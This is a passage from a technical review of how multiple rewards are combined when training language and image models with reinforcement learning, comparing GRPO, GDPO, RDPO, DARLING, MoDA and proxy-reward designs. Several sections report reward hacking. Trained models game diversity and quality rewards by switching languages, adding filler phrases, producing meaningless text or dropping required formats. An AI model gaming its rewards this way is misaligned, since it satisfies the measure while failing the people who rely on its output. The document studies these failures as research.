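| Olaleye and colleagues, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |

GRPO and GDPO differed most with three rewards, where GRPO's results varied far more between seeds (a standard deviation of 7.6 points, against 1.2 for GDPO). With four rewards, GDPO reached a clearly higher training reward but no higher accuracy on new prompts, although that accuracy was measured for only two seeds. Normalising each reward separately probably prevents some bad runs, but it does not reliably improve a GRPO run that is already working.

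### When rewards overlap

Adding normalised rewards still counts anything they have in common more than once. Reward-decorrelated policy optimization (RDPO) is meant to remove this duplication. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed it at the Chinese company Meituan for the LongCat-Flash model and describe it in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*.

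RDPO first normalises each reward in a way that reduces the influence of extreme scores. It sorts the outputs by score, spaces them according to the logarithm of the gaps between their scores, and converts their positions to values on a bell curve. With ordinary normalisation, if one output in a group of 16 passes a binary check, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so that one output accounts for half of the total adjustment.

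The second step, called whitening, multiplies the vector of normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a running estimate of their covariance matrix. The resulting values are uncorrelated, and RDPO adds them up. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both. An ordinary sum would give each reward a weight of 1, but whitening reduces the weight of each correlated reward to 0.75 and leaves the third at 1.

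Whitening two rewards of equal variance cannot change the balance between them, because it multiplies both weights by 1/√(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. RDPO used two rewards for three of its four kinds of task (mathematics, code and instruction following), so whitening there could mainly change how much each task counted relative to the others. Only writing had three rewards: length, a reward model's score and a checklist of requirements.

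Bai and colleagues also compared the methods on a smaller model from the same family. RDPO scored highest on six of seven benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, it scored 83.6%, against 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for GRPO. The exception was creative writing, where the score fell from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. The new normalisation alone scored 27.5 and whitening alone scored 25.2, so RDPO, which combines them, did worse than either step.

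The large LongCat-Flash model showed the opposite pattern. Its creative-writing score rose from 70.6% to 82.5% with GRPO and 89.0% with RDPO, while results on mathematics and code were mixed. The comparison did not include GDPO, so it does not show whether decorrelation caused the improvement.

Whitening can also train a model against one of its rewards. Olaleye and colleagues whiten the rewards before applying weights a and b, with a larger than b, and prove that the second reward's effective weight becomes negative when

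ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. Removing what two almost identical rewards share leaves mainly the difference between them, and training pushes that difference in favour of the more heavily weighted reward.

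This happened in their mathematics runs, where the format reward counted only for correct answers and therefore closely tracked the accuracy reward. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the model had learned to give correct answers without the requested format. On tool calling with three or four rewards, the same method's training reward was nearly 4% higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower with three rewards and about 3 points lower with four. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend it for improving accuracy.

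*CorrGRPO* (2026) makes a smaller change, replacing the covariances between rewards in GRPO's divisor with correlations, which don't grow with the rewards' scales. It reports better results on code, tool calling and agent security. The change leaves the total reward unchanged, so it affects how much each prompt counts but cannot stop one reward from dominating within a prompt.

Whether developers should correct for overlap between rewards depends on what the weights are meant to do. If the goal is to maximise the weighted sum of the original scores, overlap is no reason to change the weights, and normalising each reward separately already departs from that goal. If the weights are meant to set how much each distinct quality matters, counting a shared quality twice is a mistake.

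### When one reward is easier than another

A model can make more progress on one reward than on another even when both influence each update equally. In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect on how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was 0.25. Staying under a length limit is much easier than solving competition problems, so the model learned to do it at almost any weight.

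Changing the reward worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The 57.7% is above the starting model's 55.4%, even though only 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 85.6% before training. With either algorithm, this change improved accuracy slightly more than switching from GRPO to GDPO had under the original length reward.

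An easy reward can also cause trouble after the model has learned it, because the remaining differences between outputs on that reward are mostly noise but still affect the advantage. Suppose four outputs score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a reward the model has nearly mastered, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a harder one. GRPO gives the first output an advantage of zero and the second +1.63, so training does not reinforce the only progress on the harder reward. GDPO gives them +0.32 and +0.84, which is still the wrong order. If the first output had scored 0.4 on the harder reward, GRPO would have favoured it, but GDPO's advantages would not have changed.

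He and colleagues propose stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), which weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean across the batch. For a binary reward, this is 3 when 10% of outputs pass and 0.33 when 90% do, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. GDPO's normalisation treats these two cases alike.

SAW gave small improvements. On tool calling, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% with the 3-billion one. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with the larger. SAW also raised scores for Reddit summaries, but the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a method that compares the rewards' gradients added about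 160% to 190%.

The coefficient of variation is a rough guide to how much a model still has to learn. It depends on where the reward scale starts, so He and colleagues had to shift the correctness reward, which runs from −3 to 3, before using it. A noisy reward with a low average would also keep a high weight even if the model could learn nothing from it. Their experiments used only two rewards at a time.

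Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that easy rewards can make a model worse on harder ones. They trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tested seven existing ways of combining them. These included fixed weights, adjustable weights of the kind Moskovitz and colleagues used, and methods that combine separate gradients. All seven had this problem with at least some of the models. With some methods, accuracy fell quickly as answers became short and superficially clear. Others maintained accuracy but neglected conciseness and clarity.

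Lu and Jiang explain this with a formula for a small training step:

change in the average of reward m ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

where η is the step size, rₘ is an output's score on reward m, s is its combined score, and the covariance is over the model's current outputs. The step multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηs), so a reward rises if outputs with high combined scores also tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly.

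Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 50% are concise and 50% are clear, but none of the correct answers is concise or clear. With equal weights, every correct answer has a combined score of 1, while wrong answers average 1.25. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is −0.04, so training makes the model less accurate even though accuracy is one of its rewards. Normalising each reward before adding them brings the covariance to zero, so accuracy initially neither falls nor rises. Without normalisation, the covariance becomes positive if the weight on accuracy is raised above 1.25.

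The weight required for each reward changes as the model changes, so Lu and Jiang's method monitors each reward's covariance and raises the reward's weight when the covariance falls below a target. In their tests, it gave the best balance of the three rewards. It also kept the highest accuracy with one of the three models, but the adjustable-weight method ended slightly more accurate with the other two. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because its covariance target for accuracy was nearly twice that for each of the other rewards, whereas fixed weighting treated all three equally. The problem was also more severe for some models than others, and one of the three could improve on all the rewards under some of the existing methods.

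### Comparison with a single reward

Nearly all of these experiments compare different ways of combining rewards. They show that a poor result with GRPO may come from how GRPO handles a sum of rewards, so such a result is weak evidence against composite rewards in general. They provide much less evidence that a composite reward is better than a strong single reward.

Ichihara and colleagues do report one such comparison. Training the Sarashina model on BLEURT alone raised its BLEURT score from 0.66 to 0.70, while training it with MO-GRPO on both rewards raised the score to 0.69. The second reward therefore reduced translation accuracy very little, and MO-GRPO also raised readability from 0.70 to 0.76. However, they do not report a readability score or a judge's verdict for the model trained on BLEURT alone, so it is unclear which translations readers would prefer.

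*GDPO* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards for test results and length. On four benchmarks, the model's pass rates were 1 to 3 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. A third reward was then added for programs that run without errors, whether or not their answers are correct. With GDPO, this lowered the share of programs that failed to run by 4 to 11 points, but also lowered the share of tests passed by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

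The reported results do not include a model trained on correctness alone. For mathematics, an obvious single-reward baseline would give 1 for a correct answer within the length limit and 0 for anything else. No other component could dominate this reward, and a short wrong answer would receive 0. The baseline might be harder to learn from than the composite, because a correct answer slightly over the limit would also receive 0.

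## Whether a diversity reward widens outputs

Most of the composites described so far combine measures of quality, such as correctness, helpfulness and length. Training on several of them might preserve variety as a side effect, because an output that scores well with one reward model may score badly with another, or outputs may stay varied only if diversity is rewarded directly. There is some evidence that combining quality measures preserves variety and much more that rewarding diversity directly does, although models can exploit a diversity reward too.

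### Variety as a side effect

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the variety of generated images after training with one reward and with two. They trained FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, on HPS-v2.1, a reward model built from people's choices between images. In other runs they added CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches its prompt, as a second reward. They use "preference mode collapse" to mean that a generator converges on the look its reward model favours, such as glossiness or overexposure.

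Their test set, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things. A quarter of them specify a face by age, ethnicity and features. The others specify an art style, a number of objects to arrange, or a tonal property such as dim lighting. Each category has its own measure:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between generated faces, using vectors from a face-recognition network. Lower values mean more varied faces.
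- Style coverage finds the real painting closest in style to each generated image. It estimates what share of the paintings the generator would reach with unlimited images, and divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
- Layout spread is one minus the average overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt.
- Tonal spread adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

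The table compares the starting model with three existing training methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which adapt GRPO to image generators, ran for 300 steps, while SRPO ran for only 20.

| Method | Rewards | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
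| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPS | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| SRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

With HPS alone, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost variety on all four measures, while SRPO lost it only in tone. Adding CLIP increased Flow-GRPO's variety on every measure and recovered roughly two thirds of what it had lost on style, layout and tone. For DanceGRPO, CLIP increased variety on three measures but reduced style coverage further. For SRPO, CLIP increased variety in tone but reduced variety on the other three measures.

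This is decent evidence for a side effect, but the effect may not come from balancing rewards as such. CLIP rewards following the prompt, and most of DivGenBench tests whether images differ when the prompts ask for different things. A generator that follows "black and white" more closely will score better on tone. Layout spread is the only measure that compares images from the same prompt, and it improved for both GRPO methods.

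Adding the second reward also lowered the final HPS score. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.310 to 0.367 when training on HPS alone, but only to 0.343 when training on both rewards. DanceGRPO reached 0.361 with HPS alone and 0.333 with both. Stopping the HPS-only runs earlier might have preserved just as much variety, and a comparison at equal HPS scores would have tested this.

### Correcting the reward instead of adding one

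Chen and colleagues prefer to repair the single reward. HPS turns the image and the prompt into vectors and scores the image by their cosine similarity. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowers the score of a glossy image, which is closer to what people would give it. Their method, D²-Align, looks for a direction b that makes a similar correction to every prompt. It replaces the prompt's vector e with

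e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b rescaled to length 1, and ω is 1.5. For 3,000 steps the image generator stays frozen while training adjusts b to raise the corrected scores of the generator's own images. Then b stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected score for 20 steps. A likely reason this helps is that the generator's ordinary images already score well under the corrected reward, so there is less to gain from making them glossier.

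With HPS as its only reward model, D²-Align produced more variety than the starting model on all four DivGenBench measures. It also beat all three existing methods trained with both HPS and CLIP. Adding CLIP to D²-Align slightly improved two measures and slightly worsened the other two.

A 20-step run has less time to collapse than a 300-step run, so the more useful test is the one in which the team put the learned b into DanceGRPO without changing its other settings. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal spread from 0.259 to 0.437. But the HPS score ended at 0.319, barely above its starting value, and the scores for visual appeal and for rendering the requested objects stayed slightly below the starting model's. Some of the variety probably remained because training had changed the model less.

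Human judgements are more encouraging. Twenty evaluators compared the starting model with the four trained ones on 100 ordinary prompts and chose D²-Align's image as best overall 48.2% of the time. In a separate test of tonal variety, they chose D²-Align 33.7% of the time, the starting model 26.7% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

When outputs lose variety because the reward model is biased towards one style, a better single reward can restore much of it. This would not help when the reward is already accurate and gives several good answers nearly equal scores, because even small differences in score are enough for one answer to dominate, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed.

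### How a diversity reward works

With a quality reward alone, eight copies of a good joke all count as good, but if a diversity reward is added, each extra copy lowers the reward for all the copies.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built such a reward into GRPO at Meta. Their method is called DARLING, for diversity-aware reinforcement learning, and each training step works as follows:

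1. The model produces eight outputs for a prompt, and a reward model or answer checker scores the quality of each.
2. A trained classifier compares the outputs in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing.
3. Each output gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other outputs that differ from it in meaning.
4. The reward is the quality score multiplied by the diversity score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The advantage is this reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

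In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others and score 1.

The effect on training can be large. Suppose six of eight outputs are the same joke, with a quality of 1.0, and the other two are different jokes with a quality of 0.8. If the reward is quality alone, the common joke gets an advantage of +0.05 and the other two get −0.15, so training narrows the outputs further. With DARLING, the common joke's reward is 1.0 × 2/7, or about 0.29, and the other two keep 0.8. The common joke's advantage becomes −0.13, and the other two get +0.39.

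This pressure is self-limiting, because an unusual answer earns less reward as it becomes more common. In large groups and without a KL penalty, training would settle where quality × (1 − probability) is the same for every answer. In the earlier example, the three answers scoring 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8 would have probabilities of 39%, 36% and 24%, compared with 72%, 27% and 1% when training on the scores alone at β = 0.05. The extra variety lowers average quality from about 0.98 to 0.93.

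Multiplying also means that an output with a quality score of zero gets zero reward, however unusual it is. The quality scores must not be negative, though, because a bad output's reward would then fall further the more unusual it was.

### Results for writing and mathematics

For open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on human judgements of whether two responses were equivalent. They then trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. Scores on AlpacaEval and the two versions of ArenaHard are the percentage of the time a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The ArenaHard scores are for creative-writing prompts only. The EQ-Bench score is a rating of creative writing, and the NoveltyBench score is the number of distinct answers to the same prompt.

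| Model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard 2.0 | ArenaHard 1.0 | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, start | 31.9 | 7.1 | 30.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 45.5 | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, start | 44.6 | 17.7 | 64.9 | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 79.2 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 1531 | 4.26 |

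DARLING had the best result on every measure at both model sizes. It also beat DivPO, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer unusual good answers to common ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DivPO produced 4.34 distinct answers but scored below ordinary GRPO on all four quality tests.

However, the GRPO baseline in the table divides by the group's standard deviation and DARLING does not. Removing this division from GRPO raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 48.7 to 52.6 and its ArenaHard 2.0 score from 61.1 to 68.1. This change, which is unrelated to diversity, therefore accounts for more than half of DARLING's advantage on AlpacaEval and about nine tenths of it on ArenaHard 2.0. It does not similarly explain DARLING's greater variety, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

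The division also weakens the diversity reward, which produced 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that the division magnifies. A developer who tried a diversity reward with standard GRPO, which includes the division, could easily conclude that such rewards hardly work.

Counting distinct answers favours DARLING, because its classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses. One sample prompt shows both real gains and doubtful ones. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a few sentences of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ,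 but someone who only wanted the name of a shop might consider them the same.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words more often, also increases variety and takes much less compute. In tests of both methods at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, DARLING gave a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO.

For mathematics, a language model labelled pairs of solutions as equivalent or not, and the team trained a second classifier on those labels. The quality reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The next table gives average results, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of competition problems.

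| Model | Correct on one attempt (pass@1) | Correct at least once in 128 (pass@128) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 points on pass@128. The largest gain was on HMMT, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where the smaller model's pass@128 was 27.1% before training, 26.7% after GRPO and 39.2% after DARLING.

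This is stronger evidence than the count of distinct answers, because the diversity reward did not contain pass@k. The baseline is also fairer, since Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference with a pass-or-fail reward. They attribute the higher accuracy to better exploration, but DARLING may also learn from more problems. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from that problem. If seven use one method and the eighth uses another, DARLING gives the seven an advantage of −0.11 each and the eighth +0.75.

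Like Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling, DARLING gives uncommon answers a higher reward, but it can also preserve different methods of reaching the same answer. Whether it does depends on how well its classifier distinguishes between methods, and the classifier's labels came from another language model.

### Modes and a quality gate

Some questions need varied answers, while others need one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a way to switch variety on and off. The paper reports that a model asked to name a shade of blue gave 40 different shades in 100 answers after training, compared with 18 before.

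Mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA) adds a short instruction for each of the six outputs in a training group, starting with "You are role 1" for the first, "You are role 2" for the second, and so on. The instructions do not describe the roles, and training rewards the model for answering differently under each. After training, a user can run a prompt under all six roles to get a varied set of answers, or leave the instruction out to get one ordinary answer.

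The reward for each output is

λ₁ · quality + λ₂ · gate · distance + penalties

MoDA's distance measures how far an output's embedding is from the nearest other embedding in the group. If three of six outputs give one answer, two give another and the last gives a third, DARLING's diversity score is 0.6 for each of the first three, 0.8 for each of the next two and 1 for the last. MoDA would score the first five near zero, because each has a near-copy, and give the last a high score.

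The gate is 1 if the output's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. To set the threshold, the team sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model and calculated

threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

For example, if the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer scoring 2.5 gets no credit for being unusual, while one scoring 3.1 gets full credit even though it is worse than the starting model's average. The gate therefore excludes very poor answers but not mediocre ones. Distance had a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so among answers that pass the gate, being different probably counts for much more than being better.

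The penalties apply to long answers, answers in the wrong language, and answers that mention the role or have broken formatting.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. On Infinite-Chat, a held-out set of open-ended questions, the average distance between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482 with step-by-step reasoning off, and from 0.136 to 0.909 with it on. The next table shows the other three diversity tests, which also score answer quality. NoveltyBench uses creative prompts. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses to explain data, and in PreScience it proposes a plausible future paper based on earlier ones.

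| Test | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, reasoning off | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench, reasoning off | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience, reasoning off | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, reasoning on | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench, reasoning on | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience, reasoning on | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

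The answers became more varied in all six cases, but their quality fell in five. The paper's main claim, that MoDA improves both variety and quality, is based mostly on average accuracy across seven general tests, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off. The team measured that accuracy without the roles, but the gains in variety come from using them. Two multiple-choice tests account for more than 80% of the net gain in accuracy. With reasoning on, average accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 76.8%.

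Embedding distance is also close to what training rewarded. A separate classifier that predicts whether two answers differ showed a much smaller improvement on Infinite-Chat with reasoning off, from 0.400 to 0.472. For comparison, the team also used DARLING to train the same starting model on the same data. DARLING scored 0.430 on the classifier and 0.203 on embedding distance, but its general accuracy fell to 57.9%. These results are much less favourable to DARLING than its developers' own, perhaps partly because the starting model was different.

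### Which parts of the reward matter

The team also trained versions of MoDA with parts removed or replaced. These runs were half as long as the main one, so MoDA's distance is lower here. Accuracy is the average percentage over the seven general tests, and distance is measured on Infinite-Chat.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, no training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
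| Quality reward only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Gated, one role | 69.0 | 69.9 | 0.239 |
| Gated, six roles (MoDA) | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Training on quality alone left the distance at 0.131, almost the same as the starting model's 0.132, while every version with a diversity reward raised it. This is good evidence that outputs do not become more varied unless diversity is rewarded, at least with one quality reward. Neither this experiment nor DARLING's trained a language model on several quality rewards, so the side effect seen with images remains untested in language models.

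The roles seem to add little variety. Using one role for all six outputs still gave a distance of 0.239, about 86% of MoDA's gain over the starting model. The main benefit of the roles is probably that they allow switching between varied and ordinary answers.

A plain weighted sum was hard to tune. A diversity weight of 1 gave a moderate improvement, but at 10 the model's answers with roles became useless. No run tested a weight in between, so a careful search might have found a good one. Li and colleagues, who first put both scores on the same scale, had less trouble with addition. Their sum gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for multiplication, at similar quality. A gate or a product mainly makes the weight less critical, because a very bad answer then gets little or no reward for being different.

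### How models exploit diversity rewards

There are far more ways to write an unusual bad answer than an unusual good one, so a diversity reward is easy to hack. The version of MoDA trained on diversity alone produced outputs almost as far apart as unrelated texts can be, but it answered only 10.7% of the general questions correctly when using its roles.

Measures based on wording are especially easy to exploit. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with the share of an output's four-word sequences that appeared in no other output. On creative writing, the judges rated the results about as highly as DARLING's, but they scored only 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench. In mathematics, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, which created new word sequences without a new solution. Average accuracy on one attempt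 fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% from training on correctness alone.

A diversity reward that compares meanings instead of words can still be exploited. When the MoDA team trained another model, GLM-4-9B, the model switched languages so often that the team raised the penalty for switching at least a hundredfold. The model also exploited the quality reward, which favoured long answers, by opening with pointless phrases about being a model. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Deleting the phrases raised the score by about a fifth, but it was still well below the starting model's.

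Milder pressure can produce answers that are acceptable but odd. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA gave six different titles, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. All four are real novels, but some are much weaker answers. The similar titles also suggest the model had found an easy way to vary its answer.

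In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme failure in long conversations between language models. Three copies of a model talked to one another for hundreds of rounds with no set topic. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped moving far from where the conversation had begun, and separate conversations stayed fairly similar. This happened without further training.

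The team tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different prompts, mixtures of models and higher temperatures. Only training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a diversity reward, using GRPO, significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. But the transcripts showed that each conversation had degenerated into repeating a different sequence of mostly meaningless words, which increased the measured distance between them. The distance travelled within each conversation did not reliably increase, and the vocabulary stopped growing early.

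This result has limited bearing on DARLING and MoDA. It comes from one small model and one version of the reward. It also comes from a conversation, where each output becomes part of the next prompt, so small faults can build up over 200 rounds. DARLING and MoDA sampled separate answers to a prompt and combined diversity with a quality score.

It does show that embedding distance cannot distinguish useful variety from nonsense, since incoherent text scored as highly varied. Another of Kong and colleagues' experiments produced the opposite error, with incoherent text scoring as almost identical. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model grew about 36-fold and its text became largely incoherent, but the distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

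## Reward design for open-ended questions

In general conversation and writing, no program can check whether an answer is right. Developers can count an answer's words, compare it with the question, or have a language model score it, but each is only a proxy for what a reader would value. A composite reward for mathematics can include one nearly exact component, but for open-ended questions every component has errors that training can exploit.

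The right amount of variety also depends on the question. Someone who asks several times how to make a good first impression might welcome different advice each time, but a model should give the same answer whenever it is asked how many *Fast and Furious* films there are. A diversity reward applied to every prompt would improve the advice but make the film count less reliable.

### A reward built from simple measurements

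Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reproduce the effect of a trained reward model with measurements that anyone can inspect. They used four:

- Length is the number of words divided by 100.
- Non-repetition is the share of the answer's three-word sequences that are unique.
- Relevance is the similarity between the question and the answer, using vectors from a network built for document search.
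- Reference similarity compares the answer with a reference answer from the dataset in the same way.

The formula depends on the type of question:

open-ended question: reward = length × non-repetition × relevance

closed question: reward = non-repetition × reference similarity

Kim and Seo rescaled reference similarity to the same range as length. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types beforehand, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

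Multiplying the scores for length, non-repetition and relevance gives the model less incentive to pad its answers than adding them does. Suppose length is scored in hundreds of words. A 200-word answer scores 0.9 for non-repetition and 0.8 for relevance, and a padded 400-word version scores 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 1.44 and 1.2, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward. The sums are 3.7 and 5.1, which would favour the padded one. Multiplying still doesn't limit length, because doubling the length raises the reward unless the product of the other two scores falls by half or more.

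They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they measured the training reward and a gold reward on 805 test prompts. The gold reward came from StarlingRM-34B, a large open reward model. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rewards over training on two datasets. A value of 1 means they always rose together, and a negative value means the gold reward tended to fall as the training reward rose.

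| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full design, with question types | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. An earlier study reported that rewarding length was enough, but it trained for at most 400 steps, so it probably stopped before the decline. Relevance alone failed in much the same way. These results support composite rewards, since each extra component delayed or prevented an exploit that the simpler reward allowed. However, word count is a very weak single-reward baseline.

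### Comparison with trained reward models

Kim and Seo also trained models against StarlingRM itself and against UltraRM-13B, a smaller open reward model. The next table gives results for AlpacaFarm. Win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. GPT-4 also judged what percentage of sentences were on topic. The last column measures how closely the model's answers match reference answers on 119 other language tasks. A fall there means that training damaged abilities the model already had.

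| Reward | Win rate | On-topic sentences | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2 | 88.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1 | 64.5 | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 41.6 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 41.5 | 84.8 | 22.6 |
| Full design | 37.2 | 86.4 | 34.9 |
| Full design, random question types | 34.8 | 82.6 | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1 | 85.1 | 28.8 |
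| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0 | 87.3 | 17.3 |

The full design beat UltraRM on all three measures without using any preference data. StarlingRM gave a higher win rate than the full design but halved the score on other tasks, which the full design left unchanged. Separating the question types lowered the win rate by about four points but fully restored the score on other tasks. Assigning the types at random removed much of this benefit, so it depended at least partly on how the questions were labelled.

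In one sample, the prompt asked for three antonyms of a word. The model trained with the full design gave three, while the model trained without question types kept listing words well past the limit.

The StarlingRM result also weakens the evidence from the correlations reported above. Kim and Seo used StarlingRM as the gold reward, but training directly on it damaged the model's performance on other tasks. A steadily rising gold reward therefore shows that the composite agrees with StarlingRM, but does not rule out this kind of damage. Kim and Seo acknowledge that StarlingRM may not measure true quality accurately.

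The composite also had an advantage in the comparison, because it used a reference answer for closed questions, which the trained reward models did not have, and the test on other tasks rewards answers that stay close to a reference. Results were less favourable on Anthropic-HH, where the full design beat UltraRM on two benchmarks but lost 23.4% to 28.0% on AlpacaEval, the benchmark used for the win rates above.

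The full design was poor at judging individual answers. On RewardBench it picked the better answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM and 85.1% for StarlingRM. It could still train a competitive model, probably because a crude measure of relevance or repetition can stay roughly correct on outputs unlike those in a reward model's training data. In longer runs with two stronger starting models, however, the gold reward levelled off after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 2,000 steps for a 13-billion-parameter one.

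### Variety that depends on the question

Kim and Seo measured variety by sampling ten answers to each question and comparing their wording with Self-BLEU. The full design made answers to closed questions more consistent and answers to open-ended ones more varied. The model trained on StarlingRM showed a similar pattern. When the reward did not depend on the type of question, answers to both types varied too much.

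The full design achieved this without a diversity reward, so a composite of quality measures can affect variety in language models as well as in image generators. But the experiment does not clearly show whether balancing several rewards prevents mode collapse. Answers to closed questions became consistent because the reward pulled them towards one reference answer. For open-ended questions, long answers that wander off topic in different directions also score as varied on Self-BLEU, and Kim and Seo did not count the different ideas in the answers.

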